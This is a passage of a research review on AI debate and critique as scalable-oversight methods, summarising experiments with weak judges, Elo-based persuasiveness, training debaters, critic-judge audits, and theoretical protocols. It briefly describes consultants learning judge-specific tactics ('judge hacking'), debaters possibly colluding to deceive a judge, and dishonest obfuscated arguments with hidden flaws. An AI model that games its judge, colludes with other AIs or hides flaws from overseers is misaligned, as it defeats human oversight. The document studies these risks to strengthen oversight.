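Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested that idea in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* by varying how persuasive the AI debaters were. Two models wrote at the same time for three rounds, with a limit of 150 words per argument, while a consultant had a limit of 300. Marks in the transcript showed which quotations the software had verified, and AI judges had instructions to trust only those.

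Khan and his co-authors measured persuasiveness by how often a judge picked a debater's answer. Since some answers are easier to defend than others, each pair of debaters argued every question twice and swapped sides. The researchers then converted the win rates into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the expected win rate of debater 1 is

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

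A lead of 200 points means winning about 76 percent of the time. Nobody needs to know the right answers to calculate these ratings.

The researchers made the debaters more persuasive without retraining them. In best-of-N sampling, the debater writes N versions of an argument and another model picks the one most likely to convince the judge. Like the judge, this model cannot see the story. In critique-and-refinement, the debater revises a draft after reading criticisms of it. Best-of-N worked better, and its benefit levelled off at about 16 versions.

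Judges were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive. Khan's team rated each debater separately as a defender of right answers and of wrong ones. Debaters were more persuasive when defending right answers, and this gap grew as they became more persuasive overall, which explains the judges' higher accuracy. In a debate between two equally skilled copies of the same model, the judge's accuracy equals the win rate of the copy with the right answer. By the formula above, a 100-point gap between the two ratings gives an accuracy of 64 percent, and a 200-point gap gives 76 percent.

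Persuasion probably favoured the truth because a debater with the right answer can quote passages that really support it, while the opponent can only quote passages that seem to. The stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotations and invented fewer. When human judges got a debate wrong, the most common cause was a weak case from the debater with the right answer, usually because that debater chose quotations poorly.

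The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts with the strongest debaters and consultants, which used GPT-4-Turbo and best-of-16 sampling.

| Help for the judge | AI judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 60 |
| Consultancy | 54 | 78 |
| Debate | 76 | 88 |

An AI judge that could read the story scored 92.5 percent. On a larger set of 400 questions, debate closed about 60 percent of the performance gap between a judge with no help and one that could read the story.

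In consultancy, the same optimization made judges less accurate. Suppose a judge accepts a fraction a of the consultants who argue for the right answer and a fraction b of those who argue for the wrong one. Each kind appears half the time, so the judge's accuracy is

(a + 1 − b) / 2.

If a consultant is equally likely to defend a right or a wrong answer, and the judge accepts 90 percent of the right ones and 60 percent of the wrong ones, the judge's accuracy is 65 percent. If the consultants become more persuasive and these rates rise to 95 and 85 percent, accuracy falls to 55 percent. In the experiment, optimization helped consultants more when they were defending wrong answers. Khan and colleagues suggest that their models' earlier training had already made them good at defending right answers, which left more room to improve at defending wrong ones.

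The judge was also part of the problem. In a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael says that the AI judge in these experiments sided with consultants about 90 percent of the time. A judge that sides with nearly every consultant will be right only about half the time, whatever the consultants say.

Khan's team also found that more rounds of debate can hurt a weak judge. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy as a judge fell significantly after two rounds, while the stronger GPT-4-Turbo stayed accurate. AI judges also favoured longer arguments. Kenton and colleagues found in their 2026 reinforcement-learning study that a weakened judge benefited from an extra rebuttal, so the best number of rounds may depend on the task and on whether the debaters have trained against that judge. In Khan's study, human judges who could question the debaters did no better than those who read a finished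 transcript.

### Training debaters by self-play

Choosing the best of 16 arguments leaves the debater unchanged, but debate is supposed to be a training method. Ansh Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes an earlier attempt to train debaters, which did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, reported the first success, after training Llama3-8B, a small open model, to debate copies of itself.

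The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, further trained on people's verdicts so that its stated confidence better matched how often it was right. This training also made it less inclined to believe a lone consultant. The debaters were much smaller models than the judge, and their advantage came from having access to the story.

On each turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches for the same side, and the debate continued from each. The judge's final confidence in that side became the reward for the speech. The researchers then used a variant of direct preference optimization, a method that makes a model more likely to produce the better of two texts. The usual version records only which text is better, but theirs also used the size of the difference. For speeches with rewards r₁ and r₂, the training target was a probability of

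1 / (1 + e^(−7(r₁ − r₂)))

that speech 1 is better. If the judge ends up 80 percent confident after one speech and 60 percent after the other, the target is about 0.80. If the figures are 80 and 79 percent, it is about 0.52, and the model learns little from the pair.

Training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31 to 67 percent. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points on 433 test questions, although the training never used the right answers as a reward. Arnesen and colleagues trained a consultant in the same way. The share of the time it convinced the judge rose from 36 to about 50 percent, but the judge became no more accurate.

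After training, the debater quoted almost twice as much of the story as before. The consultant quoted less, though this trend was noisy, and almost all the quotations in its second speech repeated those in its first. The debater's improvements also carried over to GPT-4o, a judge it had not trained against, much more consistently than the consultant's did. The consultant seems to have learned tactics that worked on its training judge in particular, which is an early form of judge hacking.

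Arnesen's team also tested how much the debaters' replies to each other mattered. Averaged over training, the judge was right 68 percent of the time with one consultant. Averaging its verdicts on two separate consultants, one for each answer, raised this to 72 percent. Showing it both consultants' speeches together raised it to 75 percent, even though neither consultant had seen the other's case. Full debate reached 77 percent. Most of the improvement therefore came from letting the judge hear a case for each side. One-round debates, in which neither debater can reply, were as useful to the judge as two-round debates. This seems to conflict with the original theory of debate, which relies on lies being easier to refute than to tell.

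### Removing the hidden text

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine tasks. In three, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not: QuALITY; a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles; and a version of GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, in which the hidden text was an expert's explanation. In five others, the judge and debaters saw the same material: the ordinary GPQA questions, exam questions from many subjects, questions that invite common misconceptions, school mathematics with solutions written as code, and logic puzzles. The ninth task combined text with images that everyone could see.

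The debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges were four models of different strengths. Debate gave more accurate verdicts than consultancy across the tasks. When there was no hidden article, debate compared less favourably with a judge answering alone than it did with consultancy.

| Judge | Debate against judge alone, hidden text | Debate against judge alone, no hidden text |
|---|---|---|
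| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same as debaters) | Better | Worse |

GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0, the middle two judges, are the fairest test of a capability gap, because Gemma was probably too weak to use the debates and Gemini Pro 1.5 was as strong as the debaters. When there was no hidden text, debate helped these two judges little or not at all. Where there was a hidden article, every judge did best when it could read the article.

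The researchers examined 12 logic puzzles that the strongest judge got wrong after a debate. In 11 of them, the judge had made its own logical error. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge could not use that criticism. Training judges to assess debates might help, since these models had probably had far more practice at answering questions directly than at judging debates.

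Kenton's team also examined open versions of consultancy and debate, in which the consultant or one debater argues for the answer it would choose itself. Consultants who chose the wrong answer convinced judges as easily as those who chose the right one. In debate, judges rejected wrong choices much more often, but they also rejected right ones slightly more often. On the hidden-text tasks, consultancy gave higher overall accuracy because judges usually accepted the consultant's answer, which was usually right.

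That accuracy would be misleading if the verdicts were used for training. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) argues that researchers should measure how much an agent gains by telling the truth, instead of how often the judge is right. If a judge believes a truthful agent with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the proposed measure is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29. If the judge believes both equally, the measure is zero, and training a model on the judge's verdicts doesn't reward it for telling the truth over lying.

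### What a quotation gives a weak judge

Verified quotations are especially useful to a weak judge, who can trust them and only has to decide which answer they support. Khan and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4-Turbo judge debates with quotations alone, arguments alone, or both. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotations lowered accuracy because it let the debater with the wrong answer explain the evidence away. The researchers kept the arguments in their main experiments because they were more natural for human readers.

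The human workers in the 2022 experiments had also gained from excerpts but not from arguments. Success on QuALITY may therefore show mainly that two opponents are good at finding the relevant passages. Kenton and colleagues raise this objection themselves and doubt that people supervising superhuman systems could rely on such a tool. Finding the passages is still useful. Michael's human debaters revealed only 3.5 percent of the story on average, and their judges came within about nine points of the estimated ceiling. Opposing searchers could similarly help a reviewer who must decide a question about thousands of pages of company records, but they could not help a reviewer who has read a proof and cannot follow it.

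Defenders of debate can reply that it still favours the truth when debaters have nothing to quote. Kenton's team found that every debater was more persuasive when defending right answers, including on tasks without a hidden text. Debate also limits the damage from misleading advice. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges assessed claims about Covid-19 and climate change. Consultants helped them a lot when right but made them much less accurate when wrong. Debate gave steadier results, especially for the weaker judge.

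Part of this advantage may exist because developers had trained the models to be honest, and the models argued poorly for answers they would not have chosen. Michael's human debaters did not have that limitation, and judges still did well, but only in debates with a hidden story and quotations from it. The reply also depends on the debaters really opposing each other. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) warns that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

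Debate improves accuracy only if the truthful side wins more often than the judge would be right alone. If the truthful side wins 65 percent of debates before a judge who would have been right 70 percent of the time alone, the debate makes the judge less accurate even though the truthful side has an advantage. When the story is hidden, the judge alone is close to guessing, so almost any advantage for the truthful side helps. When the judge can see the whole problem, as in the tests on code and logic that Elasky and colleagues ran in 2026, the debaters have to improve on what the judge can work out alone.

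## Critiques of answers the judge can see

When a judge can see the whole problem, a second system can help only by noticing something the judge would overlook, because there is no hidden passage to quote. In 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested when a critic does this. A strong model, the proposer, answers a question. A second copy of the same model, the critic, states whether it agrees with the answer and why, and the two then argue for two rounds. A weaker model, the judge, reads the task, the answer and the exchange, and labels the answer right or wrong. In the consultancy version, the proposer defends its answer and there is no critic.

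The researchers chose tasks that software can mark, so they could check the judge's labels. They used 976 programming competition problems from CodeContests+, where a solution is right if it passes hidden tests. They also used 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The table shows how many tasks each model could solve alone.

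| Task | Debaters | Judge | Debater solves | Judge solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% |

### Measuring the gain

Accuracy overstates the usefulness of a judge that approves nearly everything. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right. A judge that approves all 100 is 70 percent accurate, but its labels don't help identify the wrong answers. Another judge, which approves 50 of the right answers and rejects 20 of the 30 wrong ones, is also 70 percent accurate, but its labels help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

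Elasky and colleagues therefore used macro-F1, which scores the labels "right" and "wrong" separately and averages the two scores. The score for one label is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of times the judge gave that label correctly, FP the number of times it gave the label by mistake, and FN the number of times it should have given the label but didn't. The judge that approves everything scores 0.82 on "right" and 0 on "wrong", so its macro-F1 is 0.41. The other judge scores 0.77 and 0.57, so its macro-F1 is 0.67.

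The next table compares debate with consultancy. The gains are in points of macro-F1 (0.01 is one point), with 95 percent confidence intervals. The last two columns give percentages of all answers, first under consultancy and then under debate.

| Judge | Gain from debate | Wrong answers approved | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 16.0 → 8.7 | 3.5 → 3.4 |
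| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 18.3 → 8.3 | 0.8 → 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 27.7 → 18.5 | 2.5 → 0.8 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 13.5 → 13.5 | 4.6 → 3.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 13.3 → 14.9 | 10.3 → 7.5 |

Debate helped three judges and made no measurable difference to the other two, for whom a gain of less than about three to five points could have gone undetected.

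About half of debate's gain over consultancy for Qwen3.5-35B came from the wording of the judge's instructions. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and work through its own test. The judge sometimes responded by inventing faults. It rejected one correct program, which both debaters had approved, on the grounds that a line would overwrite the last item in a list, although the line before it prevented this. With simpler instructions, the judge's score under consultancy rose from 69 to 77, while its score under debate barely changed. The gain from debate fell to 7.3 points, still statistically significant. The researchers did not repeat the logic experiments with simpler instructions, so those gains may also be too high.

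Having more to read did not by itself help the judge. When two consultants each wrote and defended an answer, Qwen3.5-35B labelled answers no better than with one consultant, and Qwen3-4B did significantly worse.

### Fewer wrong answers rewarded

For the three judges that improved, debate mainly reduced the number of wrong answers they approved. This would change what the proposer learns if the labels were used as rewards. About 74 of every 100 solutions by Qwen3.5-122B were right. Under consultancy, its judge approved about 70 of the right solutions and 16 of the wrong ones, so nearly one reward in five would have gone to a wrong solution. Under debate, about one in nine would have.

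In the logic puzzles, a one-sided defence and a critique affected the judge differently. When the judge, Claude Opus 4.5, saw only the answer, it rejected right answers in 21.0 percent of cases and approved wrong ones in 16.0 percent. After it read the proposer's defence, it rejected right answers in only 2.5 percent of cases but approved wrong ones in 27.7 percent. The defence helped the judge recognise correct rules, but it also made incorrect rules look convincing. When a critic was added, the judge approved fewer wrong answers without returning to its earlier rate of rejecting right ones.

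### A better critic and a judge that checks

In all five pairings, the debaters were better at checking answers than producing them. They solved between 60 and 74 percent of the tasks, but as checkers they were right 76 to 91 percent of the time. Because every pairing had this advantage, it can't explain why debate helped in some and failed in two. The gap in solving ability between debater and judge doesn't explain the difference either. On the same programming problems, the gap was 8.5 percentage points for the larger Qwen pairing, where debate helped, and 8.7 for gpt-oss, where it didn't.

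Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at the judge's task, telling right answers from wrong ones. They define the critic–judge gap as the difference in macro-F1 between the critic and the judge working alone. The gap was large in the three pairings where debate helped, slightly negative for gpt-oss, and less than one point for the smaller Qwen pairing.

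Their second condition is that the judge must treat the critique as a claim to check, not as testimony. Suppose a critic writes that a program fails when the input is zero. A judge that treats this as a claim works through the program with zero as the input, while one that treats it as testimony notes that the critic and the proposer disagree and decides whom to believe.

In one programming problem, the task was to build a tree, a branching structure of n connected points, whose branch sizes add up to a given number s. The proposer's program rejected s as too small only when s was less than n. The judge, working alone, traced the examples in the problem and one easy case, then approved the program. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. The judge worked this out for itself and tried n = 3 and s = 3. The program should have reported that no such tree exists, because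 the smallest total for three points is 5, but it didn't. The judge changed its verdict, and didn't need to know how to write the program to do so.

The gpt-oss judge received an equally useful critique and ignored it. The proposer's program printed 4 for n = 0, where the right answer was 1. The critic identified this case but misstated what the program would print. The judge then wrote a table of tests in which a special line of code handled n = 0 and printed 1, but the program contained no such line. The judge approved the program with 99 percent confidence.

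The researchers had Claude Opus read samples of the judges' reasoning to find out how common this was. The table shows how often judges did some checking of their own when they reached the right verdict.

| Judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
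| gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The two judges that gained nothing from debate checked less when a critic was present. They seem to have relied on the critic's work instead of doing their own. No person verified Claude's ratings, and each figure for the programming tasks comes from only 51 to 89 transcripts. But the drop for gpt-oss-20B is too large to be sampling error.

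The evidence for the critic–judge gap is stronger than the evidence that checking is necessary. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't separate their effects. With a critic's help, the successful judges scored within three points of the critic's own macro-F1, so a judge that copied the critic's verdict would have done about as well.

Checking matters more if a critic might be mistaken or dishonest. These critics could agree with the proposer and weren't trained to mislead the judge, but they still made mistakes. On programming problems, they objected to a correct solution in 3.0 to 10.7 percent of cases, often because they had traced the code wrongly. One critic left out a line that updated a counter, and repeated the faulty trace after the proposer pointed out the omission. False objections were rare on logic puzzles, at 0.8 to 1.7 percent. The researchers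 suggest that a false rule is hard to defend when it can be checked against several worked examples, while a false trace can easily convince a judge that isn't running the code.

Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. Results also varied between judges when Carro and colleagues ran debates about little-known scientific and technological developments. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 percent, but that drop was not statistically significant.

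### One critique was enough

Removing the rebuttals made almost no difference. In the successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict after one critique as after a full debate in 94 to 99 percent of cases, and its macro-F1 did not change significantly. With Claude, the shorter version cost about half as much per task.

Rebuttals changed the verdict of the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, from rejection to approval 104 times and from approval to rejection 28 times, but its error rate stayed almost the same.

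These results concern verdicts on finished answers. Rebuttals may matter more in training, where Kenton and colleagues found that they help a weakened judge.

### Auditing a critic before using it

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's less formal account of the experiments, recommends a test before relying on debate for a new kind of task. The developer collects a small sample of answers already known to be right or wrong. The critic and the judge label them separately, and the developer compares their macro-F1 scores. The developer then runs short debates and reads the judge's reasoning to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

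The published figures are enough to do this audit for the larger Qwen pairing and for gpt-oss. For every 100 solutions, the critics did the following:

| Critic | Approved right | Rejected wrong | Approved wrong | Rejected right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 70.2 | 19.2 | 7.2 | 3.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 64.7 | 15.1 | 17.3 | 3.0 |

For the Qwen critic, the F1 score for the label "right" is

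(2 × 70.2) / (2 × 70.2 + 7.2 + 3.5) = 0.93.

The critic's score for "wrong" is 0.78, so its macro-F1 is 0.86, about 20 points above the judge's 0.66 alone. The judge's checking rate also stays high, at 97 percent with a critique and 94 percent without one. The pairing passes both parts of the audit. In the experiment, adding one critique to the answer raised the judge's macro-F1 by 18.5 points.

The gpt-oss critic scores 0.86 on "right" but only 0.60 on "wrong", for a macro-F1 of 0.73. The smaller judge it is supposed to help scores 0.79 alone, so the critic is worse than the judge. Seeing a critique also lowers the judge's checking rate from 67 to 16 percent. This pairing therefore fails both parts, and the critique indeed brought no gain.

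The critic was the larger model but the worse checker, and it approved more than half of the wrong solutions. It was a copy of the proposer, so it may have tended to miss the proposer's mistakes. The judge's instructions were also more sceptical than the critic's. With the simpler instructions, the gpt-oss judge's score alone fell to 0.72, about the same as the critic's. The audit therefore has to use the same instructions as the final system.

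These two examples don't test whether the audit can predict anything, because its conditions came from the same results. A small sample could also mislead. The confidence intervals for the gain were 17 to 20 points wide with 120 logic puzzles, and about 7 points wide for the larger Qwen pairing with 976 programming problems. A few dozen labelled answers would reveal only a very large critic–judge gap.

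The audit is also hardest to do where it would be most useful. Software can grade a program, but the developer would need experts to label a research proposal reliably, and the experts may disagree.

### How large the gap can be

A critic becomes less useful as the judge's ability approaches its own. Elasky and colleagues replaced the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, with one the same size as the critic and showed it the same transcripts. The new judge was much better at labelling answers on its own, and the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. But a judge may also be too weak to check a good critique.

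*When does debate help a weak judge?* suggests that a judge must be above some threshold of capability to benefit. The ability to solve the puzzles can't define that threshold alone, because Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one in eight and still benefited.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Joshua Engels, David Baek and their co-authors try to predict how often oversight succeeds from the difference in general ability between the two models involved. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard (the judge in a debate) and a Houdini (the debater). Each model has a general Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' replies, and separate ratings for its skill as Guard and as Houdini in each game. They calculate the Guard's chance of winning from the difference between its Guard rating and its opponent's Houdini rating, using the same formula that Khan and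 colleagues used for debaters.

The researchers assume that skill in a game depends on general ability, g, in three phases. Below a threshold g₁, the model is too weak to play and small improvements make no difference. Between g₁ and a higher threshold g₂, its rating in the game rises in a straight line,

E = E₁ + α(g − g₁),

where E₁ is the rating of a model too weak to play and α is how many game points each point of general ability is worth. Above g₂, more ability brings no further benefit, just as a perfect player of noughts and crosses can't improve.

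The values of α for the two roles determine how each side's chance of winning changes as models improve. Suppose a Guard and a Houdini are evenly matched, α is 1 for the Guard and 2 for the Houdini, and both gain 100 points of general ability. The Guard is then 100 points behind in the game, and its chance of winning drops from 50 to 36 percent.

Engels and his co-authors tested 13 models in debates on 20 questions from each of four datasets. On three datasets, more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters did not fool judges more often. On the fourth, ability made little difference in either role. The result for debaters doesn't show that a judge can resist a strong deceiver whose opponent is weak, because a stronger model also argues better for the right answer.

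They also studied chains of oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. Every step has to succeed, so if two steps each have an 80 percent chance of success, the chain has a 64 percent chance. With the best number of steps, they estimated that debate would succeed 51.7 percent of the time when the final system was 400 Elo points above the trusted model. Their estimates for three other games, including finding malicious code, were between 9.4 and 13.5 percent.

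Debate's figure is higher mainly because a judge that picks a side at random is right half the time. Debate's estimate of 51.7 percent therefore means that the method achieves almost nothing at that gap. The estimate is also an extrapolation, because the strongest model tested was only 274 points above the weakest.

If a judge is too weak to choose between two arguments, the debaters could try to settle the dispute themselves. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had two strong systems look for the crux of their disagreement and let either adopt the other's answer. On expert-level questions with no hidden text, judges were right 62.1 percent of the time with this method and 49.2 percent with ordinary debate. But a judge who accepts an answer because both systems agree on it relies on their testimony. Jiang and colleagues assume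 that the systems generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and they acknowledge that their method is as vulnerable to dishonest systems as debate is.

### Training the judge and letting it check facts

Another response to a large gap is to train the judge to use debates. *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates*, a forum report, describes an early attempt. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many school subjects, and each had one right answer and one plausible wrong one. The experimenters trained each judge on 500 debates labelled with the right answers and compared it with a judge trained on the same questions without the debates.

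On 1,000 new questions, debate raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 69.2 to 73.2 percent and GPT-4o mini's from 73.0 to 79.3 percent. Their accuracy was 75.2 and 79.8 percent when the debaters chose the best of four drafts for each speech. Even with debates, a GPT-3.5 judge without this training never did better than the trained judge did without debates.

The gains are modest, and the result is preliminary. Training on debates by models of mixed ability did not work, perhaps because the judge learned to ignore the arguments. The judge, GPT-3.5, was less accurate when weaker models debated. The experimenters took this as evidence that better debaters help the judge, but a reader pointed out that those debates also looked less like the ones the judge had trained on.

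Letting a judge check a few facts can make it less accurate. In a small, informal experiment, two Llama models debated questions about invented countries, and the judge could ask another model whether a hidden description supported a statement. The stronger of two judges chose the wrong side in 1.9 percent of debates when it could ask no questions and in 9.4 percent when it could ask two. When it could ask 20, it made no mistakes, but that test covered only 39 debates.

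The model answering the questions sometimes gave a misleading reply. More often, the weaker judge confirmed a true but irrelevant statement and then sided with the debater who had made it. This is only one experiment, with questions written by an AI system, but the judge's mistake could occur wherever a judge can check only part of an argument. To avoid it, the judge has to know which statement the disagreement depends on.

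## Cutting an argument into pieces the judge can check

Smaller steps are easier for a judge to check, but each extra step is another chance to make a mistake.

As an illustration, suppose the judge has to get every step of an argument right, and its errors are independent. If there are n steps and the judge has a chance p of getting each one right, its chance of getting them all right is pⁿ.

| Number of steps | Accuracy on each step | Chance of getting every step right |
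|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 95% | 77% |
| 20 | 99% | 82% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 61% |

Cutting the argument into 20 steps helps this judge, but with 100 steps it does worse than with the uncut argument. To do as well with 100 steps as with 20, it would need to judge each step correctly about 99.8 percent of the time. Real errors aren't independent, since a judge who misunderstands a term will probably misjudge every step that uses it. This makes long arguments somewhat less risky than the table suggests, but it also means checking the same step twice may not help.

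An opponent can save the judge from checking most of the steps. Suppose one debater presents the 100 steps, the other has to name one that is wrong, and the judge checks only that one. If the opponent always finds a bad step when there is one, the judge reaches the right verdict about 99.5 percent of the time instead of 61 percent. The real figure would be lower, because a dishonest opponent facing a sound argument would name the step the judge is most likely to misjudge.

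*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One AI system writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The writer traces the function line by line, and the reviewer disputes a line that calls a software library. The writer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version. The judge now only has to look up which version is installed.

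### Flaws that nobody can find

This method depends on the opponent finding the bad step. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes how a dishonest debater can prevent that. Their team had people debate physics questions in front of human judges. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every question they were studying, meaning an argument with a fatal error that neither debater can find.

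Suppose a 100-step argument for a false conclusion has one bad step. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong. The honest debater can say only that each step has a 1 percent chance of being wrong. If the judge checks one step at random, it will miss the error 99 times out of 100.

Now suppose the argument is sound and the opponent is dishonest. The opponent can make the same complaint, that there must be an error somewhere in the 100 steps, and the judge's random check will again find nothing wrong. The judge would have to check 90 steps to have a 90 percent chance of catching a single flaw, so the opponent's complaint saves it very little work.

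Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with prime numbers. A computer can quickly test whether a huge number is prime, but if it isn't, there is no known fast way to find its factors. An honest debater uses the quick test to show that a number has smaller factors. The dishonest debater picks a value X and claims that there is no factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't reliably say which without factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments that rest on an enormous search, but the physics arguments had no similar feature for a judge to notice.

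The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the error is either. It picks a subclaim related to the answer it has to defend. The subclaim would probably be true if the answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then argues for the subclaim the same way, with further subclaims. After many rounds, it is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost any conclusion.

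Barnes and Christiano argue that an expert who knows the right answer may not see what is wrong with an argument against it, because experts often know things in a different form from the arguments they can give to a layperson. A physicist may recognise a kind of problem from long experience. To convince a layperson, she has to replace that experience with a long chain of simple steps, and her experience may not help her find an error in such a chain. Cutting an argument down to the judge's level can therefore make it harder for the stronger party to check, a drawback that the table above does not include.

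Honest arguments also become long when debaters break them down. Barnes and Christiano give two examples that each had about 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out. The judge often needed to be at least 99 percent confident to side with the honest debater on the smallest claims, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only when random checks would probably expose it if it were wrong. The argument must be either short compared with the effort available for checking it or robust, meaning that it would take many errors to overturn the conclusion.

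### Writing the whole argument out

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid hidden flaws by requiring one debater to write out everything. The original theory, from Irving and colleagues, allowed debaters unlimited computing power. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest debater needs only a realistic amount, and the judge needs much less. The simplest version has three moves:

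1. Debater A does the whole task and writes down every step in a form that a person could check.
2. Debater B names a step that it says is wrong, or accepts the work.
3. The judge checks only the step that B named.

B can find an error by going through the steps itself, which takes about as much work as doing the task. In the prime number example, A would have to write out a test of every possible factor, so it couldn't finish its opening statement.

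Under the theorem, an honest debater needs work roughly proportional to T log T for a task that takes T steps. The number of questions put to people stays constant, however long the task is. The honest debater always wins, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. This assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question.

A second version allows for disagreement among human raters. Suppose a researcher asks A to review the evidence on whether caffeine helps college students learn. A leaves out one study because of a flaw in its methods, and predicts that three-quarters of people would agree that the study is flawed. If B objects, human raters judge only whether the study is flawed. A wins if the share who say it is flawed is close enough to three-quarters.

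Small errors in such predictions could add up over a long task, so the theorem requires a limit on their combined effect. If the probability of each answer changes by at most δ, the probability of the final conclusion must change by at most Kδ. If K is 2, for example, errors of 1 percentage point can change the conclusion's probability by at most 2 points. The number of human answers needed grows with K², not with the length of the task. But K can be as large as the number of steps, and then the method doesn't reduce the number of human answers.

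The honest side wins this version at least 60 percent of the time, and repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict raises that figure. The protocol as printed is far from practical. Even when K is 1, it tests A's prediction to within 1/600, which takes millions of human answers. The theorem is about how that number grows, and a working system would need a check that requires far fewer answers.

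The larger limitation is that A must write the full argument in a form that people can check. In the software example, the writer would have to document how and why every part of the program works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection. An AI system may reach a correct answer by reasoning that would be impossibly long to write out in human terms. Both debaters must also be very good at predicting human judgments.

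### How little the judge has to read

If the debaters do write everything out, the judge can ignore nearly all of it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the judge has to read. Its measure, debate query complexity, is the smallest number of bits (zeros or ones) that the judge must read from the problem and the debate to be sure of the right verdict on a given yes-or-no problem.

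They treat a computation as a circuit of small parts called gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob then gives the number of a gate whose output he says is wrong. The judge reads that number, the gate's output and its two inputs. If there are s gates, this takes at most

log₂(s) + 3

bits. For a circuit with about a million gates, the judge reads 23 bits, and doubling the circuit adds only one more. More generally, any problem that an efficient debate can decide needs a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the problem's length.

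So the judge's reading time need not limit debate. But the result assumes that the debaters are all-powerful, so Bob always finds the wrong gate, which he can't do when the argument is obfuscated. The judge can also check a gate against a fixed table without interpreting anything, whereas a person deciding whether a study is sound has no such table and could need an afternoon to reach one yes-or-no answer.

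### Putting a probability on each piece

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025. The prover breaks the problem into pieces, and its opponent, the estimator, only says how likely each piece is to be true, without having to find the flaw.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice receives a small opening reward if a random draw using Bob's probability matches her answer.
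2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the question into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. These imply a new probability for the original question.
4. If the new probability differs from Bob's earlier one in the direction that Alice predicted, she gains, on average, in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses.
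5. Alice chooses a subclaim, and the two repeat the process on it.
6. In the last round, a human judge decides the remaining piece, and Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from the verdict.

Whatever Alice gains after the opening reward, Bob loses. The stakes rise each round, so the human verdict counts most.

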